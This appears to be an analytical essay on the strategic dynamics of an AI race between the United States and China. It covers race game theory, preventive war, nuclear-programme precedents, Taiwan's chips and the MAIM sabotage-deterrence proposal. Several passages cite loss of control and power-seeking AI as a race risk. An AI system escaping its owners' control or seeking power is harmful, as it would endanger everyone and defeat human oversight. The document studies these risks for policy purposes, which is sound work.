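The result on information does not show that governments should keep everything secret, because the teams in the model learn about their rivals' capabilities but cannot inspect one another's safety measures or make agreements about them. Information about safety might help teams to slow down together. Armstrong and colleagues themselves warn that secrecy can interfere with building trust. The model also assumes that the teams are in the race, and Abraham and colleagues criticise it for leaving out the incentives behind the teams'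 decision to invest.

### The Manhattan Trap

Katzke and Futerman argue against racing from the same premises used to justify it. They grant that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, and that governments know this and put survival first. Only a sudden leap in capability could give such an advantage, because rivals could keep up with gradual progress.

A rival that shares these beliefs has a strong reason to attack the project before it succeeds. Katzke and Futerman argue that the leader could avoid a serious risk of war only if its rivals did not understand what superintelligence could do, if it kept its progress secret, or if its rivals expected to win. Rivals who did not understand would not be racing, so the leader would have no need to hurry. Secrecy would be difficult for a project that needed huge data centres. Rivals who expected to win would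 have to be close behind, which would leave the leader no time for safety. If spies can steal the leader's work, the lead disappears, and if they can't, its rivals have more reason to use force.

The premises also make losing control of the AI more dangerous. A system that could defeat every foreign army could probably defeat its owner's army too. The sudden leap that would make it decisive would also leave engineers very little time to check whether their methods of control still worked.

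Even if the system were obedient, an American project to save democracy from China might end democracy in the United States. The few people who controlled the system, whether in a company or in the security services, would have the same advantage over their fellow citizens as over foreign governments, which would make a coup much easier.

Katzke and Futerman conclude that the countries are in a stag hunt, which they call a trust dilemma. Each country would hold back if it were confident enough that the other would too. Neither would need to be certain of this, because a race would be so dangerous.

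Katzke and Futerman's conclusion does not follow from their premises alone, because a decisive advantage raises the value of winning as well as the harm from disaster. In the RAND model, if the gap between coming first and second grows from 8 points to 40, a country can expect to gain 10 points by hurrying alone. The expected harm from disaster must then exceed 10 points to produce a stag hunt, where before it had to exceed only 2. Katzke and Futerman show convincingly that racing becomes more dangerous on these premises, but they take no position on how likely loss of control is. Their argument is therefore strong against people who talk about a decisive advantage and ignore the dangers, but weaker against those who have considered the dangers and believe AI will be easy to control.

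### Three risks of a race

Rendall and colleagues reach a similar conclusion without assuming a decisive advantage. They argue that a race would expose a country to being overtaken, to war and to losing control of AI. At most one country can win, and it may not be the one that started the race. In the payoff tables, if both countries hurry, each still has only an even chance of coming first, but the risk of disaster is greater.

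The race could also lead to war. Rendall and colleagues fear in particular that governments would hand more decisions about nuclear weapons to machines and become less certain about the balance of power. They add that a race would worsen tensions over Taiwan, which makes a large share of the world's advanced chips.

Earlier arms races also carried the risks of defeat and war, but their weapons could not take control from the people who built them. Rendall and colleagues argue that AGI is quicker and easier to build if its makers ignore safety. A race would take time and money away from research on controlling AI. American and Chinese researchers would also find it harder to work on the problem together.

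The danger grows if many groups could build such a system, because the least cautious one may decide what happens. If ten developers each have an independent 5 per cent chance of wrongly concluding that a dangerous system is safe, there is a 40 per cent chance that at least one will go ahead. Rendall and colleagues cite a 2020 count of 72 AGI research programmes in 37 countries, although most presumably lacked the computing power to compete at the frontier.

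None of this establishes how large the risk of losing control is. In a 2023 survey that Rendall and colleagues cite, 40 per cent of AI researchers thought there was at least an even chance that power-seeking AI would emerge by 2043. But an AI that sought power would not necessarily get it. The survey shows that the concern is common among experts, but it doesn't help much to determine whether the risk is closer to 1 per cent or 10, and that difference could change the structure of the game.

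### The case for speed

The most serious argument for racing is that someone worse might win. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, who oppose racing, describe the usual fear as being that an authoritarian state will use AGI to achieve lasting world domination, abolish free elections and tighten its control over the population. Abraham and colleagues assume that the country in second place still gains something from AGI. If it instead fell under foreign rule, coming second might be worth −10 points to each country, while coming first was still worth 10. A country could then expect to gain 5 points if it alone hurried, so a 3 per cent chance of disaster, which produced a stag hunt before, would now produce a prisoner's dilemma.

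Katzke and Futerman illustrate the same fear with an American government that is about to complete a superintelligence. The government thinks there is a 10 per cent chance of losing control of the system and a 20 per cent chance that China will build one if America stops. It regards Chinese domination as no better than extinction. On these figures it should go ahead, but it should stop if an agreement cut the chance of a Chinese superintelligence to 5 per cent. It might also have reason to stop if it thought extinction much worse than domination, as many of its citizens probably would. Armstrong and colleagues found that lower enmity always makes a race safer, so people who exaggerate how bad a rival's victory would be may increase the risk of disaster.

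Aschenbrenner argued in 2024 that a country with a comfortable lead could use part of it to make AI safe. The model by Armstrong and colleagues gives this some support, since a leader that is far enough ahead in the model takes every precaution. But that lead comes from skill, and a team that gets ahead by dropping its precautions has already given up the safety its lead was supposed to provide. Rendall and colleagues also doubt that China would wait peacefully while the United States built up its lead, or that an American government would choose to use the lead for safety, noting that the Trump administration has shown little concern about alignment. The argument is therefore stronger for a cautious leader than for whichever country is ahead.

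In 2024, Congress's US-China Economic and Security Review Commission made the boldest official proposal, a Manhattan Project for AGI. Under the RAND model, such a programme would be justified if China were certain to race. But in a stag hunt, announcing one would give China a reason to race, and both countries could drop from 6 points to 3. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum similarly argue that a country can influence whether its opponent races.

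The original Manhattan Project is an awkward precedent. Scientists urged the American government to start it because they feared a German bomb. By late 1944 Allied investigators had found that Germany was nowhere near having one, but the project continued, and Katzke and Futerman point out that Soviet spies obtained some of its most important secrets. A programme started out of fear of one rival may therefore continue after that threat has gone, and may help another rival.

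Speed could also have benefits unrelated to rivals. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum acknowledge that well-behaved AGI might cure diseases and make people much richer, so a delay would have real downsides. They also consider the argument that researchers can't learn to control advanced AI until they have advanced AI to study. If this were true, slowing down would reduce the risk of disaster less than the models assume. The argument supports building more capable systems for research, but it is a poor reason to rush them into use, because researchers would still need time to study each one before the next arrived.

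The political scientist Sarah Kreps, in the volume from Perry World House and RAND, argues that developing AGI faster could make war less likely. She thinks the most dangerous period is the one before AGI, when governments cannot tell what their rivals have or what they intend to do with it. She compares it to the years from 1945 to 1962, when the United States and the Soviet Union had crises over Berlin, Korea and Cuba. A quick and visible move to AGI would shorten this period. AGI could then help leaders predict how an opponent would react to actions such as sanctions or a blockade, and so avoid escalating by mistake.

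Kreps assumes that governments and competing firms could observe test results and the scale of training. A race could easily make them more secretive, and she concedes that a country may put itself at a disadvantage if it is open and its rival is not. Openness about capability could also prompt the leader in a race to cut its precautions when it sees a rival close behind, as Armstrong and colleagues describe. Openness might therefore make governments less likely to start a war by mistake but more likely to cause an accident.

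Kreps's case also depends on how far away AGI is. She expects it in 15 to 30 years, so the period of uncertainty would be long. In the same volume, the AI policy researcher Miles Brundage predicts that by the end of 2027 AI will do almost every valuable computer task better and more cheaply than people, and he regards the speed of the competition as the danger. If he is closer to being right, the uncertain period will be short anyway, and hurrying would save little time. Most of the stability Kreps hopes for before AGI arrives would come from openness, and governments could publish test results and how much computing power they use without building anything faster.

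## Preventive and preemptive attack

Openness can help prevent wars that begin by mistake, but it does much less to prevent a war between governments that understand each other perfectly well. In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), James Fearon, who expects nuclear deterrence to survive AGI, described how such a war could start. His argument is the main support for the third premise, that a rival cannot prove it will not exploit its lead.

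### Why promises fail

Fearon asks why two countries would go to war when fighting destroys lives and property and so leaves them less to divide. Some peaceful division should suit both of them better than war, and he gives two main reasons why they may fail to agree on one.

The need for secrecy can keep a government from proving its strength to a rival. In 1904 Russia refused to compromise with Japan over Korea and Manchuria because its leaders were sure that Japan would not dare to attack. Japan's chief of staff put his country's chances at about even if it struck at once, but Japan could not prove this to Russia without revealing secret plans. A government whose AI could break into a rival's command network would have the same difficulty, because the rival would start repairing the flaws the AI exploited as soon as it saw the proof.

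The other reason is the commitment problem. A country that is growing stronger would make concessions to avoid being attacked while it is still weak. But once it is strong, it will want to take them back, and no court can stop it. The declining country foresees this and may prefer to fight while it still has a good chance of winning. War can happen this way even if neither side misjudges the other's strength or motives. The declining country does not even have to expect an attack, because it fears "the peace it will have to accept" later. A Chinese leader might think an American invasion impossible and still dread having to accept American terms on Taiwan and trade.

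Fearon's main example is Germany in 1914, whose leaders watched Russia's army grow and feared what Russia would do in the Balkans once it was stronger. Russia could have promised to hold back there, but nobody would have believed it. Fearon thinks this fear made Germany's leaders much more willing to risk war, but probably did not cause the war by itself.

### A worked example

Suppose two countries are in dispute over something worth 1 point a year, and whoever wins a war keeps all of it from then on. One of the countries is in decline. Its chance of winning a war is p now and p′ from next year, a war would cost it c points, and d is the weight it gives to next year's points compared with this year's. In a simplified version of Fearon's model, it fights if

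p / (1 − d) − c > 1 + d × max(0, p′ / (1 − d) − c)

The left side is what the declining country can expect from fighting now. If d is 0.9, the prize is worth 10 points over all future years, so an even chance of winning it is worth 5 points, minus the cost of the war. The right side is the most the country can expect from peace. Its rival can offer no more than the whole prize this year, which is worth 1 point. From next year the rival will concede only what the declining country could gain by fighting then, which may be nothing.

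| Chance of winning now | Chance from next year | Cost of war | Value of fighting now | Best value of peace | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 45% | 1 | 4 | 4.15 | Peace |
| 50% | 10% | 1 | 4 | 1 | War |
| 50% | 10% | 4.5 | 0.5 | 1 | Peace |

In the first row, the decline is small enough that peace is slightly better than war. If the country's chance of winning fell below about 43 per cent, it would fight. In the second row, an agreement to share the prize equally for ever would be worth 5 points to each country. Both would prefer that to war, but the stronger country would break the agreement next year, when its rival would have nothing to gain by fighting. The third row shows that a high cost of war can keep the peace even if the countries don't trust each other. With these chances of winning, any cost above 4 points is enough.

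The model probably overstates the incentive to attack, because in it the rising country makes all the demands and the declining country can only accept them or fight. Real declining countries can also look for allies or try to catch up.

In *War as a Commitment Problem*, Powell (2006) assumes that war destroys a share of the prize being fought over. In his model, a country attacks only if its chance of winning is about to fall by more than the share destroyed divided by the share that survives. If war would destroy 20 per cent of the prize, the fall has to be more than 25 percentage points. If war would destroy half or more, even a fall from certain victory to certain defeat would not be enough.

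A large nuclear war would surely destroy more than half of what the United States and China value. On this model, AI could therefore give either country a rational motive for preventive war only if that country's leaders expected to keep the fighting limited. Leaders might also have a motive if they thought subjugation worse than ruin, but the model excludes this possibility because it values even the worst peace at zero. Leaders who expected a rival's AI to kill their people would value that peace far below zero.

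Powell also shows that the shift in power has to be fast as well as large. If a country's chance of winning fell by one percentage point a year, its rival could avert war each year with a small concession. The risk of preventive war therefore depends heavily on whether AI spreads slowly, as electricity did, or an intelligence explosion changes the balance of power within months.

He says a country may also attack when power is not shifting, because deterring a rival for ever would cost more than trying to remove the threat. If keeping up in an AI race cost 0.3 points a year in the example, the total would be 3 points, three times the cost of the war in the first two rows. An expensive arms race can therefore make an attack more attractive even if neither side is winning.

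### Striking first in a crisis

To explain preemptive attack, Fearon imagines two gunslingers. Each would most like to shoot the other in the back, but would rather live in peace than fight a duel. There is no sheriff to keep the peace between them. Repeated encounters don't help them learn to cooperate, because the one who trusts too much may not survive to retaliate.

The same can happen to countries if attacking first improves the odds enough. Suppose a country has a 70 per cent chance of winning if it strikes first and 30 per cent if its rival does. No peaceful division of the prize is then secure unless the two countries' costs of war total at least 40 per cent of its value. Powell treats this as another form of the commitment problem, because a country that keeps negotiating gives its rival the chance to strike first.

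AI could create an advantage in striking first if each side's systems could disable the other's command network, but only in a surprise attack. In the volume from Perry World House and RAND, Brundage warns that a state might feel an overwhelming "imperative to strike first" if it believed a rival was close to neutralising its nuclear deterrent. Rendall and colleagues write that a government might enter a confrontation without knowing that its rival had already broken into its systems. The government would then be overconfident, while the rival would want to act before anyone discovered the intrusion.

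Fearon doubts that the advantage of striking first often causes war by itself. European leaders in 1914 had extreme views about this advantage, but it did not worry them until late in the crisis. He thinks the advantage mostly makes other disputes harder to settle, and that preventive motives are more common and more important. If he is right, the dangerous period with AI could begin well before any crisis, when a government first concludes that it is permanently falling behind.

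### RAND's estimate

Burdette and Demelash give the fullest account of when these pressures might lead a government to use force over AGI. Clark quotes their general rule: a preventive attack is most likely when a state expects a large shift in power to leave it exposed to a hostile rival, and believes that force is a cost-effective way to stop its decline. Their four variables spell this out:

- **The expected shift in power.** The pressure is greatest if leaders expect AGI to change the balance quickly and give whoever adopts it first a lasting advantage.
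- **The effectiveness of an attack.** A project that depends on a few vulnerable data centres is easier to stop than one with many protected sites.
- **The cost of an attack.** This includes the risk of escalation to a general war.
- **How inevitable conflict seems.** The feared conflict may be a war, or it may be excessive demands that the rival makes once it is stronger.

The worked example covers only the first and third variables. For the other two, it assumes that winning a war would settle the matter permanently and that a stronger rival would always demand as much as it could get. If an attack would only delay the rival's project, or if the rival might be content with the present arrangement, attacking is worth less than in the example.

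Burdette and Demelash examine three scenarios in which preventive pressure could lead to military action. They conclude that the probability of war is low, but that a country is more likely to attack to preserve its monopoly on AGI than to stop a rival from gaining one. Their working paper made this comparison about preventive war, but the final version, *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, makes it about preventive attacks, which might not lead to war.

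A monopolist might be more willing to fight than a country trying to prevent a monopoly. One reason is that the monopolist is much more likely to win. In the model, a monopolist whose chance of winning is about to fall from 90 to 50 per cent will fight at any cost below 8 points. A country whose chance is about to fall by the same amount, from 50 to 10 per cent, will fight only if the cost is below 4. The monopolist also knows that AGI works, whereas the other country may have to act on a forecast.

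A monopolist could instead keep its lead by improving its AI. The United States did not attack the Soviet Union to preserve its monopoly on the atomic bomb between 1945 and 1949, although some prominent people urged it to threaten war. *Riesgos geopolíticos en una carrera hacia la inteligencia artificial general* sorts the possible responses into types and distinguishes between a country whose rival is about to win and one that already has AGI and faces a challenger.

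Burdette and Demelash think leaders might launch a preventive attack only if they believed both that AGI was about to leave them permanently at the mercy of enemies bent on their destruction and that force could prevent this without starting a general war that might destroy them anyway. The second belief is very hard to hold about a nuclear-armed rival, which is much of the reason the estimate is low.

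Others think an attack more likely. Patell and Guest note that writers on the subject "vary dramatically" in their assessments. Hendrycks and his co-authors expect rivals to sabotage any aggressive bid for AI dominance, and believe the leading AI powers are already in this position. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, an essay on the online forum LessWrong, applies Fearon's two explanations to superintelligence and finds a significant risk of war before any state develops it, mainly because of the commitment problem. Katzke and Futerman cite a war game in which countries losing a race to superintelligence regularly went to war. This is weak evidence of what real leaders would do, because players don't suffer the consequences of a nuclear exchange.

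Burdette and Demelash disagree with Hendrycks and his co-authors partly about what counts as an attack. Hendrycks and his co-authors include covert cyberattacks, which states already use against one another without going to war. If rivals frequently sabotaged each other's AI projects but never fought, both forecasts would be right. The forecasts conflict more seriously if sabotage fails, because the attacker must then either accept the rival's success or do something more violent. The low estimate of war is persuasive as long as leaders believe they could not win a nuclear war, but it is little guide to how often they will try smaller attacks.

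### China's bomb, 1963–64

The history of nuclear weapons offers some evidence of how governments behave when a rival is about to gain a powerful technology. In August 1963 President Kennedy said publicly that a nuclear-armed China could pose a greater danger than any since the Second World War. A few weeks earlier he had told his envoy in Moscow, Averell Harriman, to find out whether the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev would act against the Chinese programme or accept American action against it, but Khrushchev showed no interest. Drawing on declassified documents, the historians William Burr and Jeffrey Richelson describe American studies of air strikes and of sabotage by teams from Taiwan.

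Robert Johnson, a planner at the State Department, argued against attacking China's nuclear programme. The United States had tens of thousands of nuclear weapons, so a few Chinese bombs would hardly change the balance, and fear of retaliation would keep China's leaders cautious. An attack would do the United States serious political damage and delay the programme by a few years at best. The planners also could not be sure they had found all the important sites.

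In September 1964 President Lyndon Johnson and his advisers decided against an unprovoked attack on China's nuclear sites by the United States alone. They left open the possibility of acting with the Soviet Union, or of destroying the sites if war with China began for some other reason. China tested its first bomb on 16 October. American analysts had expected it to use plutonium, but the fallout showed that it contained enriched uranium.

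This decision fits the model well, since the expected loss of power was small and the harm from attacking would have been great. Kennedy's fears turned out to be exaggerated. China kept a small arsenal for decades, and President Nixon visited Beijing in 1972. But nobody could have been confident of this in 1964. Chinese nuclear weapons also now limit what the United States can do in a crisis over Taiwan.

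In August 1969, after fighting on the Soviet-Chinese border, a Soviet diplomat asked an American official how the United States would react to a Soviet attack on China's nuclear sites. China had a small number of bombs by then. The Soviet Union may have been bluffing, and it did not attack.

### Osirak, 1981

Israel made the opposite choice about the French-built Osirak reactor in Iraq. Prime Minister Menachem Begin believed that Iraq would use it to make plutonium for bombs and that Saddam Hussein would use them against Israel. Begin also believed he had little time. The reactor was due to start operating within months, after which bombing it might spread radioactive material over Baghdad. He also faced an election on 30 June and feared that his opponent would not order the attack.

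On 7 June eight Israeli F-16s destroyed the reactor, and all returned safely. The UN Security Council unanimously condemned the raid, but Iraq was already at war with Iran and in no position to retaliate. Israel therefore suffered little for destroying what its leaders considered an enormous danger to the country. Israel was widely believed to have the only nuclear weapons in the region, so the raid is an example of using force to preserve a monopoly.

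The raid's effect is less clear. Iraq never rebuilt the reactor, but the political scientist Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer argued in *Revisiting Osirak* (2011) that the reactor was poorly suited to making plutonium for weapons and that Iraq's weapons effort had been drifting. After the attack, Saddam committed to a secret programme to enrich uranium, with many more staff and much more money. Defenders of the raid reply that Iraq still had no bomb in 1991, when defeat in the Gulf War and UN inspections ended the programme. Both accounts could be true, since the raid may have closed one route to a bomb and made Saddam more determined to find another.

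Powell shows that leaders may choose a war that is bad for their country if it improves their own chances of staying in power. Begin's opponents accused him of bombing the reactor to win votes, though his fear of Iraq appears to have been sincere. A leader who had promised to win the AI race might find it similarly hard to distinguish a threat to the country from a threat to his own hold on power.

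Two cases cannot show how often governments attack. Matthew Fuhrmann and Sarah Kreps studied attacks that governments carried out or seriously considered against nuclear programmes between 1941 and 2000. They found both more likely when the two countries had fought before, when the country with the programme was highly autocratic, and when their foreign policies diverged. This supports RAND's view that leaders' expectations of conflict matter as much as the technology. From Washington's point of view, China meets all three conditions, but it already has nuclear weapons, unlike the target countries in the study.

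### Reactors and data centres

Both decisions concerned expensive equipment at known sites, and data centres, like reactors, fit that description. A trained AI model, however, is a file that its owner can store in several places. Bombing the building where it runs would destroy valuable chips but not the model. An attack would be more effective during training, although developers save their progress regularly and could continue elsewhere. The researchers would also still know how to build the system.

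Computing power is also harder to eliminate than a single reactor. Suppose a developer trains a model at ten equal sites and an attack destroys three of them. If the other seven can share the work efficiently, a six-month training run would take about eight and a half months. That delay of about eleven weeks might decide a very close race but would seldom be worth the risk of war. To stop the project, the attacker would have to hit most of the sites, and probably keep hitting them.

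A government that tightens security to protect its AI secrets may make its project easier to attack. Katzke and Futerman point out that strict security would probably require a highly centralised project, which a single attack could cripple.

The most important difference is the target's ability to retaliate. China in 1964 and Iraq in 1981 had no nuclear weapons, but both leading AI powers have them today. An attacker might try to reduce the risk of retaliation by acting covertly. In the volume from Perry World House and RAND, Mueller observes that cyberattacks, sabotage and assassinations may be hard to trace. If the victim cannot identify the attacker, its threat to retaliate is a much weaker deterrent. But if it blames the wrong country, or finds the right one after a long investigation, the covert attack could still lead to war.

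### When uncertainty encourages attack

American officials were unsure how far China's nuclear programme had progressed, and this seems to have made them more cautious. Israeli officials were unsure whether Iraq would ever build a bomb, but their uncertainty seems to have encouraged them to act hastily.

Suppose a country has an even chance of winning a war today. If its rival's AI works, that chance will fall to 10 per cent next year; otherwise it will stay the same. If the harm from a war would be 1 point, the country does better to attack as soon as it thinks the AI is more than about 17 per cent likely to work. If the harm would be 3 points, it should attack only if it thinks the AI is more than about 44 per cent likely to work. If the harm would be more than 4 points, it should not attack even if it is certain the AI will work.

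Leaders who expect to lose little by attacking need only a modest suspicion to act, and more uncertainty is dangerous because it keeps them from ruling out the threat. If they expect to lose a lot, they need strong evidence, so uncertainty makes them hold back. The same vague report about a secret AI project might therefore prompt a cyberattack but not an air strike.

The calculation assumes that the country has to decide now. If it can still attack later, uncertainty is a reason to wait, because the evidence may improve. American leaders in 1964 thought they could reconsider an attack if war broke out, while Begin thought he had to act before the reactor started operating.

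AI has no comparable deadline. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* argues that there is "no obvious threshold" at which to launch an attack. This generally favours restraint, since a cautious leader can always ask for another month to gather evidence. But if leaders believed that an intelligence explosion could begin without warning, they might worry about not recognising the last safe moment to attack until it had passed.

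Uncertainty about how a war would go can also make war either more or less likely. Fearon notes that technologies which make total victory and total defeat more likely can reduce the temptation to fight, because countries that care most about survival will not want to gamble with it. If nobody knew what AI would do in battle, cautious leaders on both sides might avoid war. However, leaders often resolve their doubts in their own favour, as Russia's did in 1904. A government that trusted its own untested AI and dismissed its rival's would be more likely to fight.

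More information would not always make war less likely. In Powell's account, Britain was unsure of Hitler's aims in the 1930s and made concessions in the hope of satisfying him. It went to war after becoming more confident that nothing it was willing to offer would be enough. Better intelligence about a rival's AI could likewise convince a government that the threat was real, or it could reassure a government that had imagined something worse. The effect would depend largely on what leaders already expected AGI to do.

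### Taiwan's chips

American AI developers depend on a foreign supplier, as Iraq depended on France to build the Osirak reactor. Nvidia and other firms design the chips they use, but the Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) makes them, along with the great majority of the world's most advanced processors. TSMC has opened a factory in Arizona, but most of its advanced production remains in Taiwan, which China claims and could blockade or hit with missiles.

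China could therefore slow American AI without attacking the United States, by stopping chip production in Taiwan. Suppose American developers own 10 million advanced chips and buy another 5 million a year from Taiwan, while Chinese developers own 2 million and make another 1 million a year at home. After two years the Americans would have 20 million and the Chinese 4 million, a ratio of five to one. If production in Taiwan stopped at the start, the Americans would still have 10 million, and the ratio would fall to two and a half to one. These numbers are invented, but they show a side effect of American export controls, which is that making China less dependent on Taiwan's best chips also reduces what it would lose if production there stopped.

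China would still suffer serious harm, because many of its industries use other Taiwanese chips and a blockade could bring sanctions or war with the United States. China would probably gain little by capturing the factories. They rely on foreign machines, materials and technical support, so an invasion would be more likely to stop production than to transfer it to China.

Cutting off chips would also work slowly, because existing data centres would keep running and developers could continue to improve their algorithms. If an intelligence explosion were already under way and needed no more hardware, a blockade might come too late. Taiwan is therefore a more useful target for a government that expects to fall behind over several years than for one that fears a breakthrough next month.

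Taiwan creates a separate commitment problem. Fearon points out that territory can be a source of military power, so giving some up weakens a country in the next dispute. In 1939 Finland refused to hand over a few small islands that Stalin wanted for the defence of Leningrad, partly because it expected him to use them to demand more, and the refusal led to war. American leaders might similarly fear that if China controlled Taiwan's chip factories, it could later dictate terms on AI, even if it promised to keep selling the chips.

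In Powell's version of the model, war becomes the better choice only if such a concession would change the balance considerably. If war would destroy 20 per cent of what was at stake, losing Taiwan would have to reduce America's chance of winning a later conflict by at least 25 percentage points. Chips are also easier to divide than territory, because the United States can sell China some of them and adjust the number as relations change, though each sale makes China's AI stronger.

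Building more chip factories elsewhere would gradually make Taiwan less useful as a target. It might also make the United States less willing to defend the island, which could tempt China to attack for reasons unrelated to AI. Because new factories take years to build, they could also create a commitment problem. If China expected to lose its leverage over American AI once they opened, it would have a motive to act before then.

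## Threats of sabotage as a deterrent

If governments are likely to attack a rival's AI project, the rival has a reason not to start one that would provoke them. In March 2025 Dan Hendrycks, the director of the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, and Alexandr Wang, who then ran the data company Scale AI, proposed using the fear of such attacks to keep the peace. They called this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after mutual assured destruction, the nuclear stalemate of the Cold War.

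### The proposal

The argument is that a country trying to build superintelligence threatens every other country, because it might dominate its rivals or lose control of the system and endanger even its allies. Other governments will therefore threaten to disable the project, and will carry out the threat if the project continues. A country that expects this has little to gain from seeking a monopoly on superintelligence.

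In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) defend the proposal. They most want to deter an "intelligence recursion", which they define as AI research done entirely by machines, as opposed to research in which AI assists people.

The possible responses form a ladder. It runs from spying through covert sabotage and open cyberattacks to physical attacks on data centres, and finally to hostilities that have nothing to do with AI. An attacker would start near the bottom, to give its rival a chance to back down. Hendrycks and his co-authors also want governments to take several steps to keep the arrangement stable:

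- tell one another which projects they would attack and how they would escalate;
- learn to distinguish a dangerous project from a data centre that only runs consumer services;
- build large data centres far from cities, so that an attack would kill fewer people;
- avoid fortifying AI projects so heavily that rivals see it as a provocation;
- allow inspections and other checks on where chips are and what they are doing.

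The simplest version of this deterrent needs no treaty, because it relies on what each country can already see and disrupt. Hendrycks and Khoja hope it will hold for some years, until countries can verify one another's conduct more reliably.

### A forecast and a policy

The proposal is both a forecast of what countries will do and a recommendation that they do it. TIME's *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI*, an opinion article presenting the idea to a wider public, includes both. It says "we expect it will become the default regime", and then sets out what the United States must make clear to its rivals. In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, Wildeford and Delaney complained that they could not tell whether the original paper was making a forecast or a recommendation. A commenter who defended the paper conceded that this could have been clearer.

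In a later essay, Delaney separates the two claims and estimates how likely the forecast is to come true. He assumes for simplicity that the United States leads and China does the sabotaging. He thinks there is about a 70 per cent chance that China will expect American superintelligence to disempower it. He gives about a 60 per cent chance that, if China expects this, its attacks will delay American AI by at least six months, and about a 60 per cent chance that, if they do, the United States will back down rather than risk a world war. Multiplying these figures gives about a 25 per cent chance that all three happen.

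| Outcome | Probability |
|---|---|
| China does not expect to be disempowered | 30% |
| China expects it but does not cause a six-month delay | 28% |
| China causes the delay and the United States presses on | 17% |
| China causes the delay and the United States backs down | 25% |

Delaney reports only the last figure, but the 17 per cent is at least as important, because it covers the cases in which sabotage might lead to a major war. It may be somewhat too high, because he treats the three judgements as largely independent. He does note that China would be less likely to act if it expected the United States to escalate. Any attacks that took place would then tend to be those that China expected the United States to tolerate.

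Delaney thinks that even if the forecast is accurate, whether the policy is good depends on how bad a nuclear war would be, how much a slower pace would help researchers learn to control AI, and how much worse a future shared with China would be than one led by America. In an invented example, an American-led future with controlled AI is worth 100 points, a shared one is worth 80, and nuclear war and loss of control are each worth nothing. If the chance of controlling AI is 50 per cent in a race and 80 per cent after a slowdown, racing is worth 50 points and slowing down is worth 64. The policy is then better than racing only if its risk of nuclear war is below about 22 per cent.

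Delaney's practical advice depends on which outcome one prefers. He says supporters of MAIM should want data centres in remote places and cybersecurity short of the highest level, so that rivals can see what is happening and interrupt it. People who would rather the United States raced ahead should want hardened data centres and a promise of severe retaliation. He thinks both groups should support research on verification.

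### Prevention instead of retaliation

MAIM differs from nuclear deterrence in relying mainly on denial (the threat to make a rival's bid for AI dominance fail) rather than punishment (the threat of retaliation even if an attack succeeds).

Wildeford and Delaney list seven features that make nuclear deterrence work. A nuclear attack is unmistakable, visible in time and easy to trace. The victim's weapons would survive it and almost certainly reach their targets. The weapons do not launch themselves, and both sides understand all of this. They think AI sabotage clearly lacks four of these features and may lack the other three.

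Hendrycks and Khoja reply that a government would not need weapons that could survive a first strike, because it would be disabling an AI project it considered a threat, not retaliating for an attack. They compare this to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme. This answers the objection about surviving an attack, but denial has another weakness.

In an early critique that Hendrycks and Khoja quote, RAND researchers Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr pointed out that the threat of sabotage may not deter a country from pursuing an AI project. The country loses the project whether it gives it up or a rival sabotages it. If the two losses are about the same, the country may as well try.

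Suppose a country's project would use resources worth 10 points and bring benefits worth 100 if it succeeded. If sabotage would stop the project but do no other damage, the country should give up only if the sabotage is more than 90 per cent likely to work. If successful sabotage would also do 50 points of other damage, for instance by destroying chips its economy needs, the country should give up if that likelihood is above 60 per cent. Extra damage makes the threat much more effective, but it also makes sabotage look more like war.

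Hendrycks and Khoja answer that MAIM would be useful even against a country that refused to stop. The country would have to spend money on protection, might choose less dangerous research methods, and would reveal its intentions by ignoring repeated warnings. These are real benefits, but they come from slowing a rival and learning about it, and they can exist even when deterrence has failed. Hendrycks and Khoja also doubt that any country would continue if it expected such a strong response. That is less certain if its leaders believe that stopping would mean permanent subjugation.

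For threats of sabotage to deter anyone, at least five conditions have to hold:

1. The rival knows which activity would trigger an attack.
2. Other countries can detect that activity in time.
3. They are able to disrupt it.
4. The rival believes that they would.
5. A country that complies can expect them to leave it alone.

The first four roughly match a checklist in *Refining MAIM* (2025), in which David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) assesses the proposal. His list also requires that the threatened loss exceed what the rival hopes to gain, which is the problem the RAND researchers raised.

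### A known red line

Abecassis thinks fully automated AI research makes a poor red line, partly because developers approach it gradually. Each new model may do slightly more of the work than the last, so no single step seems worth fighting over. Strategists call this salami slicing. If other countries wait until machines do all the research, they will act at the last possible moment, when a permitted use such as writing software could soon turn into a decisive weapon.

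Drawing the line earlier, at the abilities that would make automated research possible, has other problems. Developers cannot reliably predict what their next model will be able to do, and they can improve a model considerably after its main training. Abilities also tend to improve together, so a system designed to be better at programming will probably be better at AI research too.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that most forecasts expect automated research to take months or years to produce superintelligence, which would give rivals time to respond. They add that deterrence does not need an exact threshold. American generals have suggested that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response. They have not said how destructive it would have to be, and nobody has tested the threshold by bringing down the American power grid. Delaney gives the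 example of Russian aircraft near NATO countries. Russia does not know exactly which incursion would lead NATO to shoot, but it is probably more cautious than if it knew that NATO would never shoot.

In both examples, however, only the response is vague. A blackout is obvious, and an aircraft shows up on radar. With automated AI research, the victim of a breach might not know it had happened, and the developer might sincerely deny it. Hendrycks and Khoja accept that a threshold as loose as "AGI" would not work, and want governments to keep discussing what they would tolerate. Such talks could clarify the threshold but would not make breaches easier to detect.

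### Detection

Arnold (2025), in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem*, considers detection the critical weakness of MAIM. American analysts might see China stockpiling advanced chips and conclude that it was close to a breakthrough, when it was actually preparing a national cloud service. They might also miss a new design for AI models that needed few chips. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model it had developed much more cheaply than comparable American ones, partly through better algorithms. Senior officials from the Biden and Trump administrations said it had surprised them.

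False alarms could outnumber real ones. Suppose there is a 5 per cent chance that a rival is running a forbidden project in a given year. Suppose also that an intelligence agency would detect a real project 80 per cent of the time, and would wrongly report one in 10 per cent of the years when there was none. Only about 30 per cent of its reports would be correct. A government might think that enough to justify a minor cyberattack but not a missile strike.

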